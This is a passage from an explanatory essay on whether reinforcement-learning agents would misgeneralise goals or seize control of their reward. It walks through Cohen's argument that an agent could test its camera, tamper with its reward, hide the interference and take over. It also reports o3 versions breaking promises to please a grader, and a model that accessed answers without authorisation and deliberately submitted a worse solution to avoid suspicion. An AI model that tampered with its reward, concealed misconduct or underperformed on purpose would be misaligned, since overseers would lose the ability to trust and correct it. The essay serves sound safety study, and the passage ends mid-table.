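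### Learning to collect the wrong thing

Another reason to expect goal-directed machines, according to AI Impacts, is that training may produce them unintentionally. Training can also produce an agent with a different goal from the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such agents in simple video games.

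In one experiment, an agent moved through a maze that contained keys and chests. It picked up any key it came across, and opening a chest used up a key. It earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless.

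*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game that shows why training doesn't catch the error. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost exactly like one that values only chests and earns nearly the same reward. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for the seven keys it doesn't need. If each step of delay made a reward worth 1% less, a 50-step detour would reduce a chest to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its original value. Training on levels like this would weaken the habit of collecting spare keys, but an agent trained only where keys are scarce has almost no reason to change.

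Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward matched what the researchers wanted, which was for the agent to open chests.

Langosco and colleagues found the same thing in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left and dodges enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

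But how can anyone tell that a program has the wrong goal, as opposed to no goal at all? The researchers' definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the program takes through a new level. Perhaps it is an agent pursuing some reward *R*, or perhaps it is a mere device following some rule *d* that never went through any optimisation:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ{*R*} *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*(τ | device) = Σ{*d*} *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

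Here η is the probability given to each reward or rule before seeing the path. The program has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the "agent" explanation.

As an invented example, suppose the two candidate rewards are "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", each with probability ½. The program jumps past the coin and runs to the end. An agent trying to reach the end would take this path with probability 0.2, and an agent trying to reach the coin would take it with probability 0.001. The total for "agent" is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.001 = 0.1005. If the total for "device" is 0.00001, "agent" explains the path far better. The probability that the agent was trying to reach the end is then 0.1/0.1005, or over 99%.

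The researchers could compute this only in a very small grid world, since the calculation is intractable for realistic games. The definition is still quite a good answer to Domingos. It requires no assumption about what the program feels or wills, and it gives a clear sense in which the program has a goal that nobody set.

In CoinRun, the problem shrank greatly when the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

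In another of Langosco's games, though, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was somewhere nearby instead. It stopped only when the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In a third game the agent learned to reach a yellow line, but nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 tests, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

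Varying the training works if you know what to vary. The designers of CoinRun could see that the coin was always at the right-hand end. A learner in a hospital would meet thousands of things that usually go together, such as a patient getting better and a patient no longer complaining. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in any environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to use an agent's training history to predict how its goals will generalise. It tests agents in new environments with two objects and counts how often they pick each one. The study calls the problem particularly pressing for leading AI systems, because companies train them in several stages with different methods.

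### Sugar, sucralose and Mink

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build a much larger claim on the same idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment on the forum LessWrong, sets out their reasoning. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it gave people a taste for sweet food and sex, which used to lead to the same result, rather than a desire to pass on genes. Once people had the means, they invented contraception and sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories.

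Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users so that they keep paying. Training leaves Mink with some internal preference that delighted users satisfy fairly well, as berries satisfy a sweet tooth. A more powerful Mink could look for something else to satisfy that preference, as people did with sucralose. It might find a stream of nonsense text that no user would ever type, and then it would no longer need users. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* gives a less strange example, an AI that finds it can best meet its goal by drugging people until they express happiness. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it.

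A plausible explanation for this is that many goals fit the same training, and learning methods tend to find simple ones. For example, "go right" is easier to learn than "find the coin". The preference for simple patterns that makes broad learning possible can therefore make it harder for developers to instil a complicated goal.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think evolution is the wrong comparison for training a network. (They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and open it by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.) Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in life. Training changes every connection in the network directly, which is closer to how a brain learns. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably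 condemn it too. Barnett and his coauthors conclude that "You do get what you train for."

That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but adjusting a network's connections directly doesn't guarantee that it learns the intended goal. The CoinRun agent was trained that way too, and it ran past the coin. The *IABIED Book Review* adds that companies often train chatbots in two stages, first fitting a reward model to people's judgements and then training the chatbot on that model's scores. This looks a little more like evolution, which shaped our sense of reward, while we learn the rest over a lifetime.

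The behaviour of language models is better evidence for Barnett and colleagues. Millions of people use these models every day in situations that were never in the training data, often with new tools, and rarely if ever find one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point to models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, which are bad but hardly signs of an alien mind.

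Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its real preferences are. Barnett and colleagues say this is like suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. I would suspect neither the colleague nor the chatbot without further evidence, but the chatbot's good behaviour is mainly evidence of how it will act in situations like the ones people have already put it in. I would also still worry about a machine that had human vices and far more power than a human.

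Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a developer who can't set a machine's goals precisely will miss them. The *IABIED Book Review* describes a reply from the history of machine learning. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all of them predict new points terribly. By the same reasoning, large neural networks should never work on new data, but they do. The argument assumes that training picks among the possibilities at random, much as the no-free-lunch average treats every rule as equally likely. Training has biases, so the outcome depends on whether they favour goals we would accept. Nobody has shown that they do in general, and they didn't in the coin and keys examples.

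The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. The CoinRun agent, for example, is reliable as long as the coin is at the end of the level. Making an AI safe on those inputs is much easier than giving it human values. It is harder with a general learner, however, because the range of situations the learner has to handle keeps growing as it learns.

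A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because we don't yet know how hard alignment (giving AI goals that people would accept) is. That seems right. The experiments show that developers can fail to get the goal they train for, but they fall far short of showing that success is vanishingly unlikely.

### A learner without human data

Much of the case for optimism is based on language models, which learn from human writing. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn mostly from their own experience, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* sketches a way to keep such agents under control. The reward would come from measurements of the world, such as sales or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam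 results. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and their answers would be used to adjust the network.

Learning would therefore happen at two levels, with the agent learning to raise the reward and the reward changing to suit the user. A little human feedback could steer a great deal of independent learning. In a podcast interview, Silver applied this to the paperclip story. Once the machine's paperclips began to distress people, he said, their distress would change the reward and the machine would do something else. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

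Steven Byrnes works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful AI will probably look like this but thinks the safety plan would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Rewarding an agent for good feedback from people has the same problem, since the agent could pressure them into giving it.

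Byrnes reads the two-level plan roughly as a weighted sum,

*r* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀,

where each *x* is a measurement, such as body mass index or company profits, and feedback sets the weights *w*. He thinks every choice of weights gives a reward that a powerful agent could satisfy in some dreadful way, so a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He supports this with examples and not a proof, and he admits that he may have misread a vague proposal. But Silver and Sutton don't offer a reward that escapes his examples either.

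Even a good reward would leave the problem of misgeneralisation. An agent that plans ahead judges a plan by its learned value function, because the reward hasn't arrived yet. In new situations, the value function's estimate can differ from the actual reward. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned judgement is against it, even though their brain's reward system would score it highly. Refusing is sensible from the person's point of view, but someone who designed the reward would see an agent overruling it. Feedback can correct the value function after the agent carries out a bad plan, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself somewhere its developers can't reach.

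The obvious response is for developers to switch the agent off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work well for a long time and make the companies plenty of money, until an agent is good enough at planning to take it into account.

Byrnes takes a different view of today's language models because of how they learn. Pre-training makes a model more likely to produce the words people wrote, so it picks up human habits, including ordinary decency, without being rewarded for them. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't automatically copy the people it observes. Byrnes imagines one watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing gets it. Whether the agent itself queues or pushes in depends on what its reward has trained it to value, so it could understand people extremely well and still be indifferent to them.

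Most humans aren't indifferent to other people, and Byrnes thinks this is because the brain's reward system makes kindness and fitting in feel good for their own sake. If someone worked out how it does this, developers might be able to copy it. Byrnes is trying to work this out and believes a solution probably exists, but he says nobody has one yet.

His argument is strongest for an agent that starts from nothing. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and a company could likewise start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Such a machine would begin with human habits and might keep many of them. Byrnes expects those habits to protect us less as more of a model's ability comes from trial and error, and he sees early signs of this in the bad behaviour of models that learned to reason by trial and error. When a commenter raised the dishonesty of one such model, OpenAI's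 o3, he answered that companies could probably train it out with ordinary feedback. He is worried about later systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, the kind Silver and Sutton want to build.

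## Would a learner trained on reward try to control the reward?

The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, although its reward was for reaching the coin. A cleverer learner might work out exactly what produces its reward and pursue that. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, and concludes that a sufficiently advanced one would try to take over the supply of its own reward. With some further assumptions about the agent's power, the paper concludes that people probably wouldn't survive.

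### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Cohen and Hutter's main example, which they explained in The Conversation, is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the learner receives the number in the picture as its reward. The learner still goes wrong even though the box is never wrong, so the failure is separate from the problem that people might describe their goal badly.

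In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that replacing the camera with economic data sent over the internet would change nothing important. Some physical system always carries the number from the thing people care about to the learner. When a host asked why nobody simply tells the learner to make the world better, Cohen replied that there is no clear way to turn a line of text into the rule a program uses to pick its actions. Language models now follow written instructions well, but developers use reward to train them to do so, and the same problem comes back.

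Nobody can write down a complete model of the real world for the learner, so it has to form its own theories of what makes the reward go up. Two of them matter here:

- The box theory: the reward equals the number on the box.
- The camera theory: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Suppose the learner starts out 99% confident in the box theory and 1% confident in the camera theory. Both theories correctly predict every reward it receives, so after a million rewards it will still be at 99% and 1%. Operators can't change this by taking great care to send only correct rewards, because those are the rewards both theories predict.

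The learner can run an experiment to test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. While the box shows 0.6, the learner holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box theory is right, the reward will be 0.6, and if the camera theory is right, it will be 1. The reward is 1, so the learner drops the box theory and then tries to control what the camera sees.

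The learner has reasoned correctly. The camera theory is true because of how the designers connected the parts. They hoped the learner would settle on a different theory, but that one is false.

Whether the experiment is worth doing depends on how far ahead the learner plans. Let *p* be the probability it gives the camera theory and *N* the number of days it expects to go on collecting reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 a day, control of the camera would earn 1, and the experiment costs a whole day's reward. Then it pays to experiment if

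*p* × 0.3 × *N* > 0.7.

If *p* is 1%, the experiment is worthwhile only when *N* is more than about 233 days. A learner that plans a week ahead won't run the experiment. One that plans ten years ahead expects to gain about 11 in reward from an experiment that loses it 0.7, and would run it even if it gave the camera theory only one chance in 1,500. In practice, holding up a piece of paper takes seconds, so the learner would lose far less.

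### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of interference reward tampering, which is narrower than reward hacking. A greenhouse controller that exploits a quirk in its screens has hacked its reward without interfering with the scoring system. The controller would be tampering if it changed the program that calculates profit or warmed the thermometer with a lamp.

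Those are different kinds of tampering. Changing the program alters how the score is worked out, while warming the thermometer, like holding paper in front of the camera, feeds false information to a program that still works. Everitt and colleagues give an example of the first kind based on a real bug. In some versions of Super Mario, a player can run any code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre have actually done this kind of tampering. They pressed the button that stimulated it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

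The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. With one diamond and three rocks on the grid, the highest reward it can get at any moment is 1. If it could reverse the signs in the reward program, it could push in the three rocks and get 3. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives would therefore reverse the signs if it could.

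One repair is to make the agent judge every plan by the reward program it has now. Three rocks score −3 under the present program, whatever a later one would give, so the agent has no reason to reverse the signs. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen objects that such an agent would still interfere with the information going into the program. Everitt and colleagues have a remedy for that as well, but Cohen says it works only if the agent already has an accurate model of its environment. A chess program can have one, but a machine working in the real world has to learn its model, and the camera theory can enter the model as it learns.

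### The six assumptions

Cohen's essay lists the assumptions behind the whole argument and defends each. In plain words, with the step each one supports:

1. An advanced agent can think up explanations of its environment at least as well as a person can. This is why it will come up with the camera theory. Cohen's example is an agent treating a depressed patient, which could hardly do better than a human therapist if it were worse at guessing the causes.
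2. It understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts sensibly on that. This is why it will consider an experiment.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera theory. This is why it won't dismiss the theory before testing it.
4. The experiment is possible and looks cheap whichever theory is true. This is why it will go ahead.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough different actions available can probably do it. This is why it will find some way to control its reward, and to protect that control against everyone else.
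6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win. This is why people will lose.

The easiest of these assumptions to doubt is that the learner has no bias against the camera theory. AlphaZero had only dealt with boards and pieces, and a theory in which the world is a chessboard is much simpler than one in which the world contains a computer whose memory records who won. Cohen agrees that a chess program would probably favour the simpler theory, but he thinks an agent that does useful work in the economy has to model the real world, including cameras and computers. He also expects developers to build agents on top of models that already contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. That was a good guess, since language models are trained on text about cameras, computers and even reinforcement learning before they get their first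 reward.

### From controlling the camera to competing for energy

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that a learner that has covered its camera with a 1 would never stop trying to make it more likely that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people could damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little. The learner would therefore try to use all the usable energy on Earth to fortify its camera, leaving none for people to grow food with. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item about the paper, notes that this last step of the argument depends on the two assumptions about what an agent can achieve and whether it would beat us.

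This learner has no other use for energy, so it would use more even to raise the camera's safety from 99.99% to 99.999%. That looks absurd because a person would have better uses for the energy. The conclusion depends on how the learner adds up its reward. If it counted only rewards received before a fixed date, or ignored risks below one in a million, it might stop well before it needed everyone's farmland.

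Attacking people also puts the camera at risk. Suppose a learner had a 99% chance of keeping its reward by interfering secretly. A successful takeover of the world might make the camera almost perfectly safe, but an attempt would succeed only 90% of the time, so the learner would do better to keep its interference secret. The argument therefore requires a machine that is nearly certain to win. A weaker one might settle for a small fraud that people would eventually discover and fix.

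Cohen accepts a limit of this sort. He doesn't expect "merely human-level AI" to pose an existential risk, except by helping to create something more advanced. To kill everyone, a machine would have to withstand every attempt to shut it off once people noticed something was wrong, including attacks with conventional weapons, which he takes to mean controlling all strategically important infrastructure. A general learner, as defined at the start, only has to be able to learn what a person can. So the argument applies to it only if it becomes far more capable than people, or helps to build something that is.

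### Does reward become what the learner wants?

The main objection is that a learner would not be interested in its reward at all. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, reward changes the connections in the network, strengthening whatever computation led up to it. The simulated greenhouse program opened its curtain in the heat because doing so had been rewarded before. It did not need any concept of reward to do this. A learner that never covered its camera in training was never rewarded for covering it, so training gave it no habit of doing so.

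This is clearly possible. Nothing the CoinRun agent did suggested that it was thinking about reward. In Byrnes's example, a person who refuses an addictive drug understands the reward it would give and still doesn't want it.

In his essay, Cohen accepts that a chess program could win a great deal of reward by trying only to win at chess. His reply concerns learners that have to master new tasks quickly. An agent might, for example, have to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. On the first play it doesn't know what the game rewards. To do well it has to try things, watch the score, work out what raises it, and do more of that. Turner's side answered that people manage this by starting with a rough idea of what counts as success in a game and then adjusting it. Cohen said that this is the same behaviour, because the player treats the score as evidence of success and pursues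 whatever raises it. Once the agent had learned that this works in new games, he saw no reason why it wouldn't try the same approach elsewhere.

The reply is directly relevant to a general learner, which is built to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. Cohen is right that such a machine must be able to work out what its reward depends on, but it is much less clear that it would then care about reward above everything else. People with a new video game will chase the score for an evening, and a few enjoy games enough to find the Super Mario bug, but most stop caring about the score once the game is over. An agent could likewise treat its reward as a clue about the current task and lose interest in it when the task ends.

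Cohen doesn't think we can learn much from people here. He argues that reward didn't produce all human drives, because evolution supplied many directly, such as attraction to other people, which often appears before any experience that could have taught it. If many human wants never came from reward, it is no surprise that people don't pursue reward at all costs. Turner's side doubted that genes could pick out a concept like death inside a brain that learns its own concepts. Cohen replied that genes evidently do something like this, even though it looks hard.

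But Cohen's explanation also counts against his conclusion for some machines. A language model gets many of its habits from human writing before it receives any reward, so it isn't a pure product of reward either. By his reasoning, it might pursue things other than reward. His argument applies most clearly to a learner that starts from nothing. For other learners, the answer depends on how much of their behaviour comes from reward, which researchers have begun to measure.

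### Designs that would escape the argument

Because the assumptions are explicit, you can look for a design that violates one. The paper discusses several such designs, and Cohen has worked on some of them.

A learner with a short planning horizon, which researchers call myopic, violates the assumption that experimenting sacrifices little reward. In the example with the box, a learner that cares only about the next seven days has no reason to spend one of them on a test. But people often want plans that run for years, which such a learner wouldn't make. Switching off learning before putting the agent to work also rules out the experiment, because the agent could no longer act on the result. Cohen doubts that many developers would give up continual learning without a good reason, and doing so would defeat the purpose of Sutskever's student or Silver's superlearner.

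A machine that only imitates people doesn't choose actions for their reward, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Developers often use a mixture, in which an agent pursues reward but is penalised for straying too far from what a person would do. The penalty weakens the assumption that the agent acts on a sensible view of what an experiment is worth, since even a valuable experiment may be too unlike anything a person would try. A related method, quantilisation, picks at random from the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best one. Cohen worries that it may severely limit what the machine can do. He also expects staying close to human behaviour to become much less useful as machines overtake people.

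A cautious agent would violate the same assumption. Cohen has a theoretical design for an agent that judges each action by the worst outcome it considers plausible. Holding a piece of paper in front of the camera could turn out badly under one theory or the other, so this agent leaves the camera alone even if the information would be valuable. When the podcast hosts asked Cohen for a problem he was stuck on, he said he was trying to make pessimistic learners of this kind work in practice, and "something's not working".

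One can also challenge the assumption that the agent can probably do whatever nobody has proved impossible. Cohen proposes sealing the learner in a room with its human operator and ending the session if anything threatens the seal. The learner acts only to get reward during the session, so nothing it could arrange outside the room would help it. He thinks this could well work, but calls it "a bit of an ordeal to set up properly".

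A popular alternative is to drop the reward and have the learner infer what people want by watching what they choose. Cohen thinks this has the same problem, because the kind of evidence the learner gets about its goal makes little difference. The evidence still arrives through some physical channel, so the learner can still treat both what people want and the signal from that channel as possible goals.

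### What o3 did when its grader and its users disagreed

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured how far a real model follows its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. In ordinary use you can't tell such a model from one that tries to do what its developers intended, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

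The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve the instructions, or recognise the test and behave accordingly. They then gave both copies a coding job that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

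The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, without any safety training. They broke the promise this often, over about 300 trials in each condition:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

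The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents about finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader favoured honesty had a much larger effect, and the model then nearly always kept its promise. This is good news if the developers control the grader and can check its judgements, but it would be bad news in a job where the model thought nobody was grading honesty.

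A second set of tests used preferences that hardly matter, such as whether to put text in double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers increased over the run. Its tendency to side with one party over another changed comparatively little when the documents left the grader out. This makes it much less likely that the increase arose only because later versions were better at absorbing documents. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

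Other models may not behave like this. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo differs from o3 in so many ways that we can't tell which difference matters, but the result rules out the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning will turn any model into a reward-seeker.

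### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

More varied training may make a learner more likely to seek reward. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for describing which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

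The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to give a simplified description of training. If a fraction *f* of a model's attempts show some behaviour, the log-odds of that behaviour are *L* = ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)). Training raises *L* in proportion to how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives.

Suppose two strategies each start out in 1% of attempts, so *L* is about −4.6. One is a trick that works in a single environment, and the other is to work out what the grader rewards, which works in every environment. Suppose also that each training step adds 0.01 to a strategy's *L* if the strategy works in that step's environment. If all 1,000 steps take place in the environment that suits the trick, both strategies gain 10. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick works in only ten steps, so it gains 0.1 and ends up in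 about 1.1% of attempts. Working out what the grader rewards still gains 10 and ends up in over 99%.

The example's numbers are invented, and it assumes that thinking about the grader helps equally on every task, which is doubtful where a simple habit is enough. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with its own toy model, adds that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough. In that model, offsetting each tenfold drop in the starting rate requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

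Some evidence supports the equation itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* set the equation's one constant from a single training run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Measurements taken before reinforcement learning also predicted whether a given bad habit would grow or shrink, and the developers used these predictions to suppress a few, such as unnecessary formatting. The same mathematics might help developers limit reward-seeking, although a motive is much harder to see in an answer than unnecessary formatting.

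More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent's problem, but it may encourage reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well in every new environment. A general learner would need more varied training than any other machine.

### From pleasing a grader to seizing the reward

The tests of the o3 versions were very different from Cohen's fortress scenario. The models chose between finishing a job and keeping a promise, and no test gave them a chance to alter the grader. Højmark and colleagues mention a model taking control of its reward process only as something that might happen "in the limit".

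They do cite a case that goes further than pleasing a grader. According to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model hid what it had done, and a takeover would also require concealment. But it stood to gain only a good mark on one task, and it left the scoring system unchanged.

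Current models also have little future reward to protect. Their training normally scores each attempt separately, so a scheme that took a month to work would get no reward, and the rewards usually stop after release. This makes *N* very small in the earlier inequality. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from a continuous stream of reward over many years, which would make *N* very large. Such an agent would be much closer than o3 to the one in Cohen's argument.

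These models may not be seeking reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that could lead a model to score well in training, and sees no special reason to expect it over the others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' cheating as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like what such a motive would produce. It also discusses how such motives could lead to human disempowerment, and calls its own analysis speculative.

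It is also unclear what "the grader" is to a model. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, says it isn't an actual person who approves or disapproves, although models do search for a literal grader in some coding environments. A model might care about the verdict of an imagined judge or about the number a computer records. This is the same choice as between the box and the camera, and the o3 experiments don't settle it because the grader's preference and the recorded score always agreed. Researchers could separate them by teaching a model that a software fault gives every answer full marks, then checking whether it still tries to satisfy the grader. A model that stopped trying would be following the recorded score, and only such a model would have Cohen's reason to guard the machine that records it.

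## How exactly would people have to specify its goal?

Even if a learner never interferes with its reward, and training gives it exactly the goal its designers wrote down, people could still be in trouble if that goal is wrong. Researchers call this mistake reward misspecification. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), describe an agent meant to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick upside down. Another agent, in a boat race, earned points for hitting targets along the course. It stopped racing and circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

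According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the danger of leaving something out of a goal depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. A greenhouse controller that maximises profit per square metre has a goal that leaves out worker safety, but if it can only work fans and curtains, it has few ways to injure anybody. A general learner could do far more, so its designers would have to specify its goal much more completely.

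Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a lower limit on how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about what people want. They think the amount is prohibitive in practice, but that depends on quantities in their formula that nobody has measured.

### Acting at random and pursuing a random goal

In their set-up, an outcome is everything the agent will observe from the moment it starts work. For a greenhouse, it might be years of readings, prices and messages from the grower. A true reward *r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1 for how good it is by the designer's standards. Nobody can write *r* down in full, so the designer gives the agent a proxy reward *r̂* instead. The agent knows the probability *P*(*o* | π) that each policy π leads to each outcome *o*, and it picks the policy with the highest expected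 proxy reward:

arg max{π} Σ{*o*} *P*(*o* | π) *r̂*(*o*)

The designer cares about something else, which is the average true reward this policy earns.

Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. Marklund and colleagues call such goals consequentialist. They are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the agent can then use any method, including ones the designer would have forbidden. The theorem doesn't cover an agent trained to copy people's actions, because its training scores the actions themselves.

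The researchers compare the agent with two others that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, which is useless but mostly harmless. If an untrained network controls a humanoid robot, for example, the robot will probably fall over and lie there. The other agent is superintelligent but has a random goal, such as maximising the number that an untrained network assigns to its camera's pictures. It would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring pictures, and a world rearranged for that purpose might look nothing like ours. In this model, the second agent is disastrous because it pursues its random goal so competently.

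Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it typed at random, it couldn't get a code change accepted. Suppose instead that it is very capable, and its proxy rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent could loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that the software still passed the tests, which would reduce outages until there was a catastrophic blackout.

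Random behaviour is harmless here only because people are already running the grid. An autopilot that acted at random would crash the plane. In the paper, a "catastrophe" is an average true reward below a safety threshold, which is set somewhere between the results of the two ignorant agents. A long blackout could count, so the theorem isn't specifically about human extinction.

### How many bits?

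Let *v* be the safety threshold. If the agent's average true reward is at least *v*, then under the theorem's assumptions

*I*(*r*; *r̂*) ≥ *D*(*v* ‖ *b*) / *p*

where:

- *I*(*r*; *r̂*) is the information the proxy carries about the true reward, in bits. One bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry on average. If the designer conveys the proxy in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits.
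- *b* is the random-goal baseline. It is the average true reward from pursuing the best random goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward.
- *D*(*v* ‖ *b*) is a divergence, a measure of how far the threshold is from the baseline. It equals *v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*)).
- *p* is the attainability of the likeliest outcome. For each outcome, take the best chance any policy has of producing it, then average that over the environments the agent might turn out to be in. The largest of these averages is *p*.

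Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the random-goal baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. Then *D* is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing *D* by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

This is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a phone. To convey it through yes-or-no questions about what people prefer, the designer would need at least 2.3 million answers. A hundred people, each answering one question every ten seconds, could give that many in less than two working weeks.

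The division by *p* is easiest to understand in the researchers' simplified case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. One in a hundred is safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. This is like dealing all the outcomes at random into a million piles, only one of which the agent can reach. The designer has to write the goal before knowing which pile that is.

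The agent will take whichever outcome the proxy ranks highest in that pile. If the proxy carries no information, the agent will pick a safe outcome 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits, and raising it to 100% takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Any of the piles could be the one that matters, so the designer needs to supply those bits for all million of them.

Other numbers give very different answers. The threshold is 0.5 throughout:

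| Random-goal baseline *b* | Attainability *p* | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
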